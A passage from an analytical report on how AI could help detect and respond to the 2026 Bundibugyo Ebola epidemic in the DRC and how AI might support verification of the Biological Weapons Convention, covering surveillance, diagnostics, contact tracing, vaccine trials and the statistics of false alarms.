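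WHO's larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), the WHO official Etien Luc Koua says that 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region now use it, and that responders in the DRC use it every day. He also reports that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two.

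Koua's figure is the best available evidence that these tools save time, and five days can matter a great deal when a disease is spreading. But it comes from one official's interview with a trade publication, and it covers ordinary databases and phone reporting as well as AI. Detection was also getting faster before today's AI existed. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a study of African outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 that found a median detection time of eight days, with detection getting faster each year. About a quarter of those outbreaks took 28 days or more to detect. A typical detection time of two days is little evidence about the slow cases, which have the most time to grow into epidemics.

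allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026) reports that WHO wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance. Africa Briefing's *WHO Africa unveils AI outbreak warning system* describes a platform that combines disease reports with climate and health-system data so that officials can see where the risk is growing.

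Sewage can reveal infections that no clinic has reported. People with some viral infections shed viral genetic material in their faeces, sometimes before they feel ill, and one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city. A laboratory reads the genetic fragments in the sample, and software compares them with known genomes. AI can help recognise a fragment that has no close match but resembles a known family of viruses. The method is much less useful where few homes have sewers, as in much of rural Africa.

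Researchers also use AI models to predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, as they did with Covid-19. But such predictions would probably have done little to prevent this epidemic. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since an outbreak in 2007. The standard local test missed it, and the existing Ebola vaccine had no proven effect on it, because both were designed for a different species of virus.

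### Designing vaccines and antibodies by computer

A vaccine's active ingredient is an antigen, usually a copy of part of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise that virus. Developers normally copy the antigen from a strain that is already infecting people, so the vaccine may be out of date by the time it reaches them.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax tried to avoid this. They gave machine-learning software all available genetic sequences of sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19 as well as many that live in bats. The software designed a single antigen with features that the whole group shares. In Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, the immunologist Neil Mabbott says evolution has left these features largely unchanged. A vaccine that targets them might therefore work against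 related viruses that have not yet infected anyone.

The team published the first human trial in June 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *New universal vaccine technology could protect us from future virus outbreaks*, nobody had previously tested in people a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The trial involved 39 healthy adults aged 18 to 50 who had already had Covid-19 vaccines. They were split into four groups, and each group received two doses a month apart, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 milligrams per dose. A fine jet of fluid, rather than a needle, delivered the DNA vaccine into the skin. The trial had no placebo group, and its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, describes it as open-label and non-randomised, meaning that volunteers knew what they were getting and were not assigned to doses by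 chance.

The vaccine appeared to be safe. Lutton (2026), in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*, reports no serious side effects. One volunteer had several severe reactions, but the researchers thought a Covid-19 infection in the week after the first injection had probably caused them.

The evidence that it works is much weaker. Antibody levels rose only modestly and did not clearly increase with dose, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*. In laboratory tests, blood from the 0.8-milligram group became better at blocking one Omicron variant, and blood from the 1.2-milligram group became better at blocking Delta. Neither group improved broadly against all the viruses tested. These increases are hard to interpret because many volunteers came into contact with Covid-19 during the trial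 and most already had considerable immunity. The trial was not designed to measure protection and was too small to do so, although Jonathan Heeney, who led the research, says the team's vaccines "will continue to provide protection" as viruses mutate. A larger second trial will study immune responses in a more varied group.

The trial also took much longer than a computer needs to design an antigen. An ethics committee approved the trial in September 2021. The researchers planned to finish recruiting in May 2022 but took until September 2023, and the results came out almost five years after approval. Researchers can work much faster in an emergency, as they did with the first Covid-19 vaccines, but they still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

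Better design could shorten this process indirectly by reducing the number of failed trials. CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* cites a US government estimate that bringing a new vaccine to the US market costs $886.8 million on average. Researchers hope machine learning will help them discard weak candidates before spending years testing them.

AI can also help design antibodies as treatments. A model proposes proteins that should bind to a chosen part of the virus, and a laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones. Claude has successfully designed proteins that bind to a target, which suggests that this first stage can now be quick. Doctors would still need trials to find out whether an antibody is safe and helps patients survive.

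### The epidemic from February to December

Most of the following dates come from WHO, BEACON and the organisers of the vaccine trial.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The epidemic probably begins |
| 9 March to 22 April | BEACON reports four unexplained illnesses or clusters in the wider region |
| 24 April | A health worker in the city of Bunia falls ill, the earliest suspected case known when the outbreak was declared |
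| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province |
| 5 to 14 May | A laboratory in Bunia finds no Ebola in the first samples, and staff send samples to Kinshasa |
| 15 May | The national laboratory confirms the Bundibugyo virus, and the government declares an outbreak |
| October | An efficacy trial begins with a vaccine made for a different Ebola virus |
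| 30 November | Organisers announce that the first vaccine made for Bundibugyo has entered the trial |
| 2 December | Confirmed cases reach 12,550 and confirmed deaths reach 6,209 |

The February date is an estimate. Viruses collect mutations at a fairly steady rate, so scientists can compare samples to estimate when they last shared an ancestor. AP's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) quotes Mohamed Yakub Janabi, WHO's director for Africa, as saying in August that sequencing pointed to February. The range of possible dates is wide. In May, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had put the first case around 1 April, according to Think Global Health (2026).

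### The weeks before the alert

If the epidemic began in February, the virus spread for 66 to 93 days before WHO received the alert. Janabi said health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. These diseases are easy to confuse with Ebola, which also starts with fever, tiredness and muscle pain. A chatbot might have suggested Ebola sooner, but doctors would still have needed a test to tell the diseases apart.

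During those weeks, BEACON reported four illnesses that looked like viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes what happened with each.

| Date | Place | Illness | Test results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, in the DRC's North Kivu province | One suspected Ebola case | None |
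| 10 March | Bulape, in the DRC's Kasaï province | One death, with similar symptoms in several other people | An unofficial report of a negative Ebola test |
| 30 March | Mpanda, in Burundi near the DRC border | 35 people ill, of whom five died | Negative for more than 200 pathogens, with further sequencing pending |
| 22 April | Kapoeta East, in South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola and three other viruses |

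Bhadelia and colleagues, who work on BEACON, don't claim that any of these were part of the epidemic. Kasaï is far from Ituri, and nobody found cases in Burundi beyond the original cluster. Unexplained clusters are common in the region, and most have ordinary causes. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI detected the epidemic in March and that officials ignored it.

The four reports are more useful as evidence about what happens after detection. Local officials also knew about these illnesses and began an investigation in each case, but as far as the public record shows, they never identified a cause.

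Better AI could have helped here by keeping the four cases open, noticing that they followed the same pattern, and recommending tests for a wider range of viruses. It could also have helped officials decide which clusters to investigate first. As an invented example, suppose officials hear of 50 unexplained clusters a year, one of which is the start of a large epidemic, and can afford full laboratory investigations of only ten. If they choose at random, they have a 20% chance of investigating the dangerous one. If AI ranks the dangerous one in the top ten 60% of the time, the chance triples at no extra laboratory cost. Enough money to investigate all 50 would raise the chance to 100%, though the tests would still have to be able to detect the virus.

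We can roughly estimate how much an earlier discovery would have helped. Health officials knew of 246 suspected cases on 15 May. To reach that number from a single case in mid-February, cases had to double about every 11 days. At that rate, there would have been only about four cases on 10 March, when even excellent software might have found no reports to read, but nearly 40 by mid-April. Health workers stopped the last Bundibugyo outbreak, in 2012, after 59 confirmed and probable cases. These figures are approximate, because many suspected cases turn out to be something else and many real ones go unreported. But they suggest that officials' best chance to prevent a large epidemic was in late March and April, when there were enough cases to notice and few enough to contain.

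### Ten days to a diagnosis

The alert of 5 May described an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that had killed four health workers within four days. A provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative, according to WHO's first notice about the outbreak (2026).

The laboratory's machine tested for genetic material from the Zaire virus, the more common cause of Ebola, so it could not detect Bundibugyo. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which had a test for the whole family of viruses, found the virus in eight samples. Sequencing then showed which member of the family it was.

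AI could have saved some of these ten days. A general AI model could have warned staff that a negative result from this test did not rule out other Ebola viruses, and prompted them to send samples to Kinshasa sooner. But experts already knew about the test's limitation, and the samples still had to cross a province where armed conflict made transport difficult. Think Global Health adds that full laboratory tests can cost much more than rapid ones, so officials sometimes rule out other diseases first. With the broader test, staff in Bunia could have identified an Ebola virus without AI and without waiting for Kinshasa.

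*The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), a briefing from MSF Access, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, warns that better tests alone would not be enough, because laboratories, trained staff, reliable transport and quick results are just as important. More than a month after the declaration, the DRC had expanded its laboratories, but patients still had trouble getting a timely diagnosis.

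If cases doubled every 11 days, as estimated, their number nearly doubled between the alert and the confirmation. An immediate diagnosis would have let responders start with about 130 cases instead of 246, a large improvement but much smaller than the gain from discovering the outbreak a month earlier.

### Whether aid cuts made detection slower

The Trump administration ended about 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in 2025. USAID had paid for disease surveillance, laboratories, training and sample transport, and some public health experts think its closure delayed the discovery of this epidemic.

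Mirugwe finds this plausible but calls the evidence circumstantial. Nobody has published a list of the surveillance projects that stopped in eastern DRC or compared detection there before and after the cuts. Conflict and remoteness could also explain much of the delay. Even when USAID was fully active, the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was not declared until about three months after its first case. But the usual detection time in Africa had been falling for years, and this outbreak took far longer to detect than the earlier median of eight days.

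The USAID cuts therefore probably made detection harder, but nobody can yet say how many days of delay they caused. AI could do some of the work USAID paid for, such as reading reports and analysing data, but it could not replace the drivers who transport chilled blood samples or the nurses who know whom to call about a suspected case.

Funding also affected the response. According to Think Global Health, the United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation promised support soon after the declaration. But by 28 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, was complaining that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. In August AP reported strikes by unpaid health workers and shortages of protective equipment.

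### Finding the people who were exposed

Without an approved vaccine, responders had to stop Ebola by finding everyone who had been close to a patient and watching them for up to 21 days, so that they could isolate anyone who fell ill before the virus spread further. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the response with targets based on earlier outbreaks. Its figures are mostly three-week averages up to 21 August.

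| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts found for each case | At least 20 | 10.6 |
| Contacts whom responders followed up | More than 95% | 82% |
| New cases already on a contact list | More than 90% | 15 to 20% (in July) |
| Credible alerts that led to an Ebola test | More than 90% | 72% |
| Confirmed deaths outside a treatment unit | None | 59% |
| Affected health zones with a safe burial team | 100% | 49% |

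The 82% follow-up rate, which seems close to the target, counts only people on the lists. If each patient had 20 contacts, the lists included only about half of them, and responders were following roughly 43% of everyone exposed. The follow-up rate had been only about 45% in early June, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sharp decline in number of suspected Ebola Bundibugyo virus cases*. It was between 79% and 84% during October and November, yet the epidemic continued, which suggests that many infections were still coming from people not on any list.

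Koua describes software that responders already had for recording contacts on phones and tablets, sharing laboratory results the same day, and mapping cases and treatment centres. In September the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) announced $3.9 million for three projects to improve the analysis (*New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). The largest combines data on cases, virus genomes and people's movements to forecast where the disease will spread. Placide Mbala-Kingebeni of the DRC's national laboratory said that the speed of the response depends on how quickly the analysis is done.

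Good forecasts could help a small team choose which villages to visit first, and an AI system could compare patients' accounts of where they had been and suggest contacts they had forgotten. But somebody still has to reach those people and persuade them to cooperate. UN News' *Ebola outbreak in DR Congo collides with conflict and hunger, WHO warns* (2026) reports that violence, attacks on health facilities and the movement of displaced people made tracing and isolation "nearly impossible". In December WHO was still blaming insecurity, shortages of resources and transport, poor mobile networks, and people's fear. Some of the missing contacts may have been hiding from the responders, and better AI tracing could have made them more afraid.

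A laboratory in Kampala, Uganda, confirmed the virus on 15 May in a sample taken from a traveller four days earlier. Uganda had ended its outbreak by late August with 20 confirmed cases, while the DRC had 7,890 by 23 September, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. Uganda had no special vaccine or treatment either. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since most of Uganda's cases came from the DRC and its health workers knew within days what to look for. But it shows that health workers could contain this virus with existing methods where they had a suitable test and could reach the people exposed.

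### The vaccine and the 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The 100 days for a Bundibugyo vaccine, counted from the confirmation on 15 May, ended on 23 August.

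By then, no vaccine had entered an efficacy trial, which measures whether vaccinated people are less likely to catch the disease. A trial called Tumaini began in October with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed for the Zaire virus. Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that ChAdOx1 BDBV, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, had entered the trial by 30 November, 199 days after the confirmation. Moderna's candidate was expected to follow, but nobody yet knows whether any of the three vaccines works.

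Faster design would have saved only part of the 199 days. The Oxford vaccine uses the same kind of harmless virus as the university's Covid-19 vaccine to deliver a gene from the dangerous virus, so its developers did not have to invent a new technology. Before the vaccine could join the trial, they needed doses, preclinical results and data from a first trial in people. WHO's advisers recommended it, along with Moderna's, on 4 November, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). The DRC's regulator also had to approve its use.

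Ervebo already existed, so its timeline gives a rough idea of how long the steps after vaccine design can take. Its trial began at least 139 days after the outbreak was confirmed. Some of that time went on deciding whether the vaccine was worth testing. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that by August WHO's experts had recommended giving Ervebo priority. At the end of that month, *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, noted that immune responses that recognise both viruses might not protect people. AI could help predict whether a vaccine for one virus will work against another, but a trial would still have to confirm the prediction.

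Judging by the gap between Ervebo and the Oxford candidate, a vaccine designed on the day of confirmation might therefore have entered the trial one or two months sooner. It could have entered even earlier if the doubts about Ervebo caused much of Ervebo's delay. Either gain would have been worthwhile, because the epidemic was killing hundreds of people a week.

The Tumaini trial also depends on contact tracing, because it enrols the contacts of confirmed patients. If most new patients have never been on a contact list, researchers will miss many of the people most likely to benefit from a vaccine. Two of the CEPI projects use computer models to simulate possible trials and estimate how many doses they would need. These models can help researchers avoid a badly planned trial, but staff would still have to recruit the volunteers.

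AI would probably save the most time if developers used it years before an outbreak. Bundibugyo had caused outbreaks in 2007 and 2012, so developers could have prepared a vaccine and completed the first safety trials long before 2026. Few customers would have paid for it, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to work on protective tools that markets neglect. A broad vaccine like the Cambridge one would be especially useful because it might cover several Ebola viruses, so developers wouldn't have to guess which would cause the next outbreak. DIOSynVax says it is developing vaccines for haemorrhagic fevers. If one of them had passed its early trials, health workers might have begun testing it in May or June.

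### Natural and engineered outbreaks

This epidemic was natural. The Star's *New transmission from animals likely caused Congo-Uganda Ebola outbreak, study says* (2026) reports that a genetic study of samples from 22 patients found that the virus differed from those in earlier outbreaks and had probably passed to people from an animal. The epidemic therefore provides evidence about how well AI helps people respond to outbreaks, but not about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely.

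An engineered outbreak might be harder to stop. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, so it moves much more slowly than an airborne virus. An attacker might also release a pathogen in several cities at once, or alter it so that common tests miss it. The negative results in Bunia show how a test for one virus can delay a response even when nobody has altered the pathogen to evade detection. For both natural and engineered outbreaks, laboratories need tests that cover whole families of viruses, and sequencing for anything those tests cannot identify.

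One epidemic can't show how much AI helps in general, especially one in an area with armed conflict, unpaid staff and a virus for which no vaccine existed. In a rich country with good laboratories and safe roads, analysis and vaccine design might account for more of the delay, so better AI could remove a larger share of it. The evidence from the DRC is closer to what we would expect if institutions limited how much AI could help. For most of the time before the alert, the illness went unrecognised, and later delays had more to do with tests, access, money and trials than with slow analysis.

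WHO could test the value of AI more fairly by comparing how quickly countries found outbreaks before and after they began using EIOS. The comparison would have to account for changes in funding, conflict and access to laboratories, and include the slowest cases as well as the average. It should also record what happened after each alert, because finding outbreaks in two days will save few lives if nobody responds.

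## Checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has never given its members a routine way to find out whether another member is secretly making biological weapons. A government that does so will try to hide it, whereas nearly everyone wants to know the cause of a natural outbreak. In September 2025 the United States proposed using AI to check compliance.

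### Why the convention has no inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, signed it in 1972, and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a weapons facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, from former American official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, puts the deaths at more than 100, although most accounts give a figure in the sixties. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no other country had the right to send inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that the military was responsible. According to New Paradigms Forum, his successor, Vladimir Putin, has gone back to denying that the programme existed.

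In the 1990s the members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Better AI might help catch cheats, but a system that collects more data could increase the worry about secrets.

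Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), a report from the meetings by the analyst Richard Guthrie, records that the group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual members' meeting, which lasted only one day.

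By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But nobody has to stand by an agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, and notes that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

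The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that new technology was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

Even if the talks in Geneva succeeded completely, they would not provide inspectors. The draft report proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop measures for checking compliance. A conference in 2027 would have to approve this proposal. The chair warned in August that if that conference only starts a new process, members might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put the results into practice.

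### The American proposal

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This was a striking change, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

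The speech contained almost no detail. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders' blog, The Trench, points out that the passage on biological weapons took less than two minutes of a 58-minute address, and that the White House published no accompanying plan.

American officials returned to the subject on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and investigate outbreaks. He mentioned verification again at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided a question from somebody at a non-governmental organisation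 about how AI could be made ready for verification.

The United States did not submit a working paper on the idea in December. When the August 2026 session opened, the only paper before delegates was one from Iran about attacks on peaceful biological facilities. As of early December 2026, no design, budget or timetable for the American system appears to be public. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, had predicted this kind of difficulty, because arms control needs years of diplomacy and the administration prefers to act alone and win quickly.

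Researchers have therefore done most of the work on how AI might help. The most detailed account, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), looks at tools already used in other fields.

### Reading what states declare

Members of the convention are supposed to send each other a report every year on their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks, but the reports are voluntary. According to Smith and colleagues, 60 of the 189 members reported every year from 2020 onwards, and another 76 reported in some of those years. As of mid-2025, 35 had never sent a report.

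The information for one country's report may be spread across its health, agriculture, defence and science ministries, and the official who has to collect it often controls none of them. AI could gather the relevant records, draft the report and flag where it differs from last year's. Other countries could use the same methods to read the reports they receive, some of which are scanned forms with long free-text notes. If a laboratory appeared in the 2024 report but not in the 2025 one, the software would flag the change so that somebody could ask about it.

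As of March 2026, nobody had used AI for these reports. Doing so looks like an easy improvement, because software can help overworked officials, and Smith and colleagues find that countries fail to report mainly for lack of staff and continuity, and less often because they refuse. AI would help much less against a government that lies, since that government can keep its reports consistent by leaving a secret laboratory out of all of them.

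### Combining trade, publications and satellite images

A secret programme still has to buy equipment, employ scientists and occupy buildings. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how AI could search public budgets, purchases, patents, scientific papers and health reports for changes that nobody would notice in any one source. For example, a laboratory that had published steadily on a dangerous bacterium might suddenly stop while ordering more equipment. An analyst would review the case, and the government concerned might then receive a question under Article V of the convention, which covers consultation.

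Trade records have exposed a biological weapons programme before. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. But those inspectors worked under a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country, so they could enter and inspect sites linked to suspicious invoices.

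In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan without inspecting it, relying on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, uses the case as a warning about judging from a distance. He says the United States suspected biological weapons, but its accusation at the time concerned an ingredient of nerve gas. The warning still applies, since many people came to doubt the evidence after the factory was destroyed.

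Governments hold better trade data than the public does, because exporters need licences for sensitive biological equipment. AI already helps with this paperwork. In South Korea, an official agency uses it to sort nuclear goods for export, and Australia's defence department has a chatbot that explains its export rules. But Smith and colleagues report that general-purpose models often misclassified products, because control lists are full of conditions and exceptions. Some companies now use software that takes the exporter through a series of questions and passes difficult cases to a person. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't find shipments that nobody recorded.

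### Genetic forensics

Investigators with a sample of a microbe can read its genome and look for signs that somebody altered it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, explains that AI models trained on many genomes can pick out features that are unlikely to have evolved naturally. In an outbreak, this could help distinguish an accident or attack from a natural epidemic. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) includes forensic methods among the tools that may be available now but were not when the protocol was being negotiated.

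Signs of genetic engineering don't prove a violation, because ordinary laboratories routinely alter microbes to study them or make vaccines. A microbe without such signs may still have come from a weapons programme. Anthrax exists in nature, so a genome from Sverdlovsk could have looked entirely natural, and investigators would have learned more from the victims' locations and the wind direction at the time. Forensics also needs a sample, which investigators usually get only after people have fallen ill or a government has let them into a laboratory.

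### Records that reveal tampering

Inspectors who visit a laboratory once a year rely on its records for the rest of the year, and a laboratory that is violating the ban could rewrite them before the visit. Smith and colleagues suggest using a distributed ledger, a shared log of which several parties hold copies.

When the laboratory moves or destroys a sample, its software makes a record and calculates a short code from it, called a hash. The software adds the hash and the time to the shared log, while the record stays private. If somebody later changes the quantity from 5 grams to 2, the altered record will produce a different hash and no longer match the log. AI could search the same records for unusual patterns, such as staff withdrawing a sample much more often than their approved experiment requires. Drug manufacturers already use AI in a similar way to spot faults in production.

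The ledger shows that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but not that the record was true, and a secret laboratory would not use the system. Getting everyone to join may also be difficult. In 2022, IBM and the shipping company Maersk gave up on a shared ledger for world trade because too few companies took part. Developers of a biological version could copy the prototypes that researchers have built for nuclear safeguards and for trade in chemicals.

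### Five violators among 50,000 facilities

If violations are rare, all of these tools will have the same trouble with false alarms as Bostrom's imagined surveillance system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 facilities worldwide could do weapons work and five of them break the ban. An AI system that examines every facility, and is right 99% of the time for both violating and compliant ones, would flag about five violators. It would also flag 1% of the 49,995 compliant facilities, or about 500.

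Let p be the share of facilities that break the ban, t the chance that the system flags a violator, and f the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

(p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 0.01% of sites violate the ban, and a system flags 99% of those sites and 1% of the rest. Just under 1% of the sites it flags will be real violations. A government accused on this basis could truthfully reply that the system is wrong about 99 of every 100 sites it flags.

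Developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% to make half the flags correct through better software alone. They would also have trouble proving they had done it, because historians know of only a handful of state biological weapons programmes since 1972, far too few to measure how well a detector works.

Adding evidence from another source is usually easier. Suppose analysts apply a different test to the 505 flagged facilities. This test is also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original system. Nearly all the violators would still be flagged, but only about five of the innocent facilities would be. The table also shows what happens if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, so that half of the innocent facilities are flagged again. The last case it covers is what a visit could add if visitors reached the right conclusion 90%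 of the time.

| Evidence | Violators still suspected | Innocent facilities still suspected | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Two tests with unrelated mistakes | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Two tests that share half their mistakes | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| Two tests with unrelated mistakes, then a visit | 4.4 | 0.5 | 90% |

Several sources of evidence can mislead for the same reason, and this is a serious problem in practice. A company that expands its vaccine factory will import more growth medium, advertise for microbiologists and construct a building. Trade records, job advertisements and satellite images would then all look unusual because of the same innocent expansion. An AI system that counted them as three independent pieces of evidence would wrongly become confident that the company was violating the ban.

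AI could help check compliance by narrowing 50,000 facilities to about ten. A small team could visit ten facilities in a year but not 505, and governments would not tolerate an attempt to visit that many.

### Why visits need consent

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, no one can visit a suspicious laboratory unless the host government agrees. In consultations, a government under suspicion can answer as vaguely as it likes. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation by the UN Security Council. The UN Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate, but only when somebody alleges that a biological weapon has been used, so suspicion about a laboratory is not enough.

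A government's refusal to allow visits is only limited evidence that it is breaking the ban. A guilty government will refuse, but so may an innocent one that is protecting a biodefence laboratory or a company with an unpatented process. Agreed rules about what visitors may see would make a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because innocent governments would have less reason to refuse. Governments have also doubted that visits would find much, since a laboratory can be cleaned quickly, as Georgetown Security Studies Review notes.

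AI might make it a little easier to get a government's consent to a visit. A government may be more willing to admit visitors with two specific questions than a team that wants to look at everything. This is a guess, since no government has yet received such a request.

### Intent, secrecy and uneven data

Visitors who get inside still have to judge what the work is for, because the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. According to Lewis, people involved in earlier control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) describes the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. It proposes keeping the definition, which has the advantage of covering weapons nobody has invented yet, and applying it through graded risk assessments.

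AI can help build a case about intent from circumstantial evidence. A factory that makes far more of a bacterium than any vaccine needs, hides its purchases and employs staff from a military unit looks more suspicious than one that does only one of these things. Governments must still judge the factory's purpose, and those with different interests will disagree. Fluegel reports that some specialists have concluded from this that true verification of the convention may be impossible. That conclusion seems fair if verification means certainty, but too strong if it means raising the chance that a violation is exposed, as verification did in Iraq.

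Owners are least willing to share the data that would help most. A competitor could identify a company's next drug from a log of its experiments, and might work out how far the work has got from just a list of dates and quantities. Smith and colleagues point to encryption methods that let two parties compare figures without showing them to each other. Other industries use such methods, but the convention's members have no common rules on what should stay confidential.

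An AI system would also have better information about some countries than others. Of the 113 countries that submitted reports in one recent year, 74 kept them restricted, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. A system that used only public reports would spend most of its effort on the other 39 countries and might flag them most often, which would give every country a reason to publish less. Treaty members can read each other's restricted reports, so a system run on their behalf would have more information than one built by a university or company. Poor countries would remain hard to assess because many of their laboratories still keep records on paper. These countries would also find it hardest to check the system's conclusions about them.

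### States that mislead the system

The calculations so far have assumed that violators behave like everyone else. In the second part of the National Defense University essay, *Artificial Intelligence*, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that a state could use AI to work out what a monitoring system detects and avoid it, or to supply false data that make its activities look normal. A state might also fabricate evidence against a rival. Russia did something similar without AI when it spent years spreading false claims about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

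Suppose that careful concealment lowers each test's chance of catching a violator from 99% to 60%. Of the five violators, three would fail the original test and about two would fail both. The five innocent facilities would still be under suspicion, so only about a quarter of the remaining suspicions would be correct, and most of the violators would go undetected. Requiring more evidence protects the innocent, but it also gives violators who conceal their work well more chances to be cleared.

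This is a good argument for using sources that a government can't easily control, such as other countries' export records, commercial satellite images and reports from people inside the programme. Forging all of them consistently would be much harder than editing one database. The same argument supports keeping some details of the system secret, but that conflicts with the demand from DiEuliis and colleagues for results that every country can understand and check. Governments are unlikely to accept an accusation from software whose reasoning they can't see.

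### Whether the obstacle is political

Most researchers who favour AI in this area want it to assist human judgement. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that AI can improve analysis but can't replace people in decisions with such serious consequences, and that its legitimacy will depend on cooperation among many countries. Smith and colleagues are more cautious. They think AI's near-term value lies in paperwork and better records, and warn that using it to judge compliance could deepen disagreements, because the convention's members have no agreed procedure for challenging a result or acting on it.

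Lewis thinks the main obstacle is getting the major powers to see the same danger and agree that they need to deal with it together. He was writing about a possible agreement to keep AI out of biological weapons, but the same applies to inspections. American and Soviet leaders did both after the Cuban missile crisis. Lewis sees little sign of either today, and suspects that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. He also thinks agreement gets harder with each additional country, which is discouraging because the convention has 189 members and makes decisions by consensus.

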